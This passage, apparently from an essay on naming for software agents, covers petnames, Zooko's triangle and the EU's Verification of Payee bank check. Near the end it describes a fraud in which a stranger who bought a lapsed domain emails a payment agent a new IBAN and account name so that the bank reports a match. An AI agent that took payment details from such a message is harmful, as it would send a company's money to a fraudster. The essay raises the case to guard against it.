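| Edge name | Someone the user already knows | Alice ⇒ Bob Jones |
| Proposed name | Whoever sent the message, for example | "Bob Jones" next to an email address |

The software can look up the address for the petname "Bob" or the petname for an address. The second lookup would expose the stranger's edit to the meeting notes. The notes may call stranger@example.net Bob's address, but the user never gave that address a petname, so the software would show it as unknown.

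Each petname belongs to one reference, so a second Bob needs a different petname, perhaps "Bob from accounts". When proposed names clash, the software has to make the difference visible. In one of the paper's examples, a call from a second branch of a pizza chain appears as "Pizza Piano.2".

An agent could write only the petname in its tool call and let ordinary code fill in the address. This would keep it from making up an address, though it could still pick the wrong Bob unless it asked.

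A petname also inherits the weaknesses of whatever it refers to. After Maria's carrier gave her old number to Tom, anyone who had saved it would still see "Maria" when Tom called. Petnames work best with references that nobody can reassign, such as a name derived from a cryptographic key. If Maria lost her key, her friends would have to confirm a new one with her, but Tom wouldn't start receiving her messages.

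### Zooko's triangle

Names like that are long strings of characters that hardly anyone can remember. In *Names* (2001), an essay signed Zooko, this is one side of a three-way trade-off now known as *Zooko's triangle*. Zooko doubted that a system of names could be easy for people to use, secure against false answers and free of any central authority. (Many later versions use "memorable" and "global" for the first and last.) The essay's examples each lack one property:

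| Names | Easy to use | Secure | No central authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web domains | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Readable names on the file-sharing network Freenet | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Hashes of files | **No** | Yes | Yes |

Zooko offered no proof and invited readers to find a counterexample. The essay also suggests getting around the problem with a program on the user's own computer that translates exact names into readable ones. People could no longer say the exact names aloud or print them on billboards.

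Finch (2012) objects that the properties aren't independent. A central authority can reassign a name, which amounts to an attack on the link between the name and its holder, so a centralised system can't be fully secure. The recycled Yahoo addresses support this, although Yahoo had no hostile intent. Finch also mentions Paul Crowley's version, which has four properties: memorable, decentralised, specific and transferable.

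People also disagree about what "secure" means. A summary quoted in *Petnames* (2006), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, counts domain names as global and memorable but insecure, because of phishing. Someone who visits paypa1.com, with a digit in place of the last letter, reaches the true owner of that domain, so the lookup worked by Zooko's definition. But the visitor meant to reach a different company, just as a user whose agent picks the wrong Bob meant a different person.

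Namecoin, which records names in a shared public ledger, is the best-known possible counterexample. *Revisiting Zooko's triangle* accepts that Namecoin has all three properties but says this doesn't really disprove the conjecture, because the properties are matters of degree. Even a perfect ledger can only establish who registered "bob", not whether that person is the Bob who came to the meeting.

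According to the summary on Schneier's blog, a petname system is secure, global and memorable, although no single name is all three. That seems right, since the exact reference can be secure and global while the petname is memorable. However, the evidence that people find such systems easy to use was thin and came from informal experiments.

### Checking the name on a bank account

A bank transfer also pairs an exact reference with a readable name. The reference is the IBAN, an international account number, and the name is the payee's. The EU now requires many banks to compare the two before the money moves, in a check called *Verification of Payee*. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains how it works:

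1. The payer starts a transfer with a name and an IBAN.
2. The payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether they belong together.
3. The payee's bank answers "match", "close match", "no match" or "verification not possible".
4. The payer sees the answer and decides whether to go ahead.

The duty began on October 9, 2025 for euro-area banks and other payment companies and covers both instant and standard transfers, according to PayTechLaw's *Verification of Payee (VoP) under the Instant Payment Regulation (EU)*. EU countries outside the euro area have until July 9, 2027, according to the ECB's *Instant payments regulation*. Banks can't charge extra for the check.

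The European Central Bank expects the check to reduce the risk of fraud. That is plausible, but there don't yet seem to be public figures for how many fraudulent or misdirected payments it has prevented.

The payee's bank decides what counts as a close match. The Euro Banking Association's *Key Challenges for VOP Matching Checks* (2025) notes that each bank may use its own criteria and is responsible for the answer. If the payer types "Bob Jones" and the account belongs to Robert Jones, one bank might answer "match" and another "close match".

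With a close match, the payer sees the name on the account and has to judge whether it belongs to the person they mean to pay. Someone who knows Bob will recognise "Robert Jones". An agent may have only the name in its records. If it accepts every close match, nobody makes the judgment that the rules leave to the payer. The agent's software should hold the payment and show both names to a person.

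Even a full match shows only that the name and the account belong together. If an agent picks the wrong Bob Jones from an address book and enters his name and IBAN, the bank will correctly report a match.

The same thing can happen with the freelancer J. Smith, whose email address a stranger took over by buying the lapsed domain. Suppose the stranger emails the company's payment agent a new IBAN. If the agent enters "J. Smith" from its own records, the bank should answer "no match", because the account is in the stranger's name. But the stranger could add that payments now go through an agency called Stone Services, and give the IBAN of an account in that name. If the agent copies both the name and the IBAN from the email, the bank will report a match. The agent's software should therefore take the name from the company's existing record and never from the message that supplied the IBAN.
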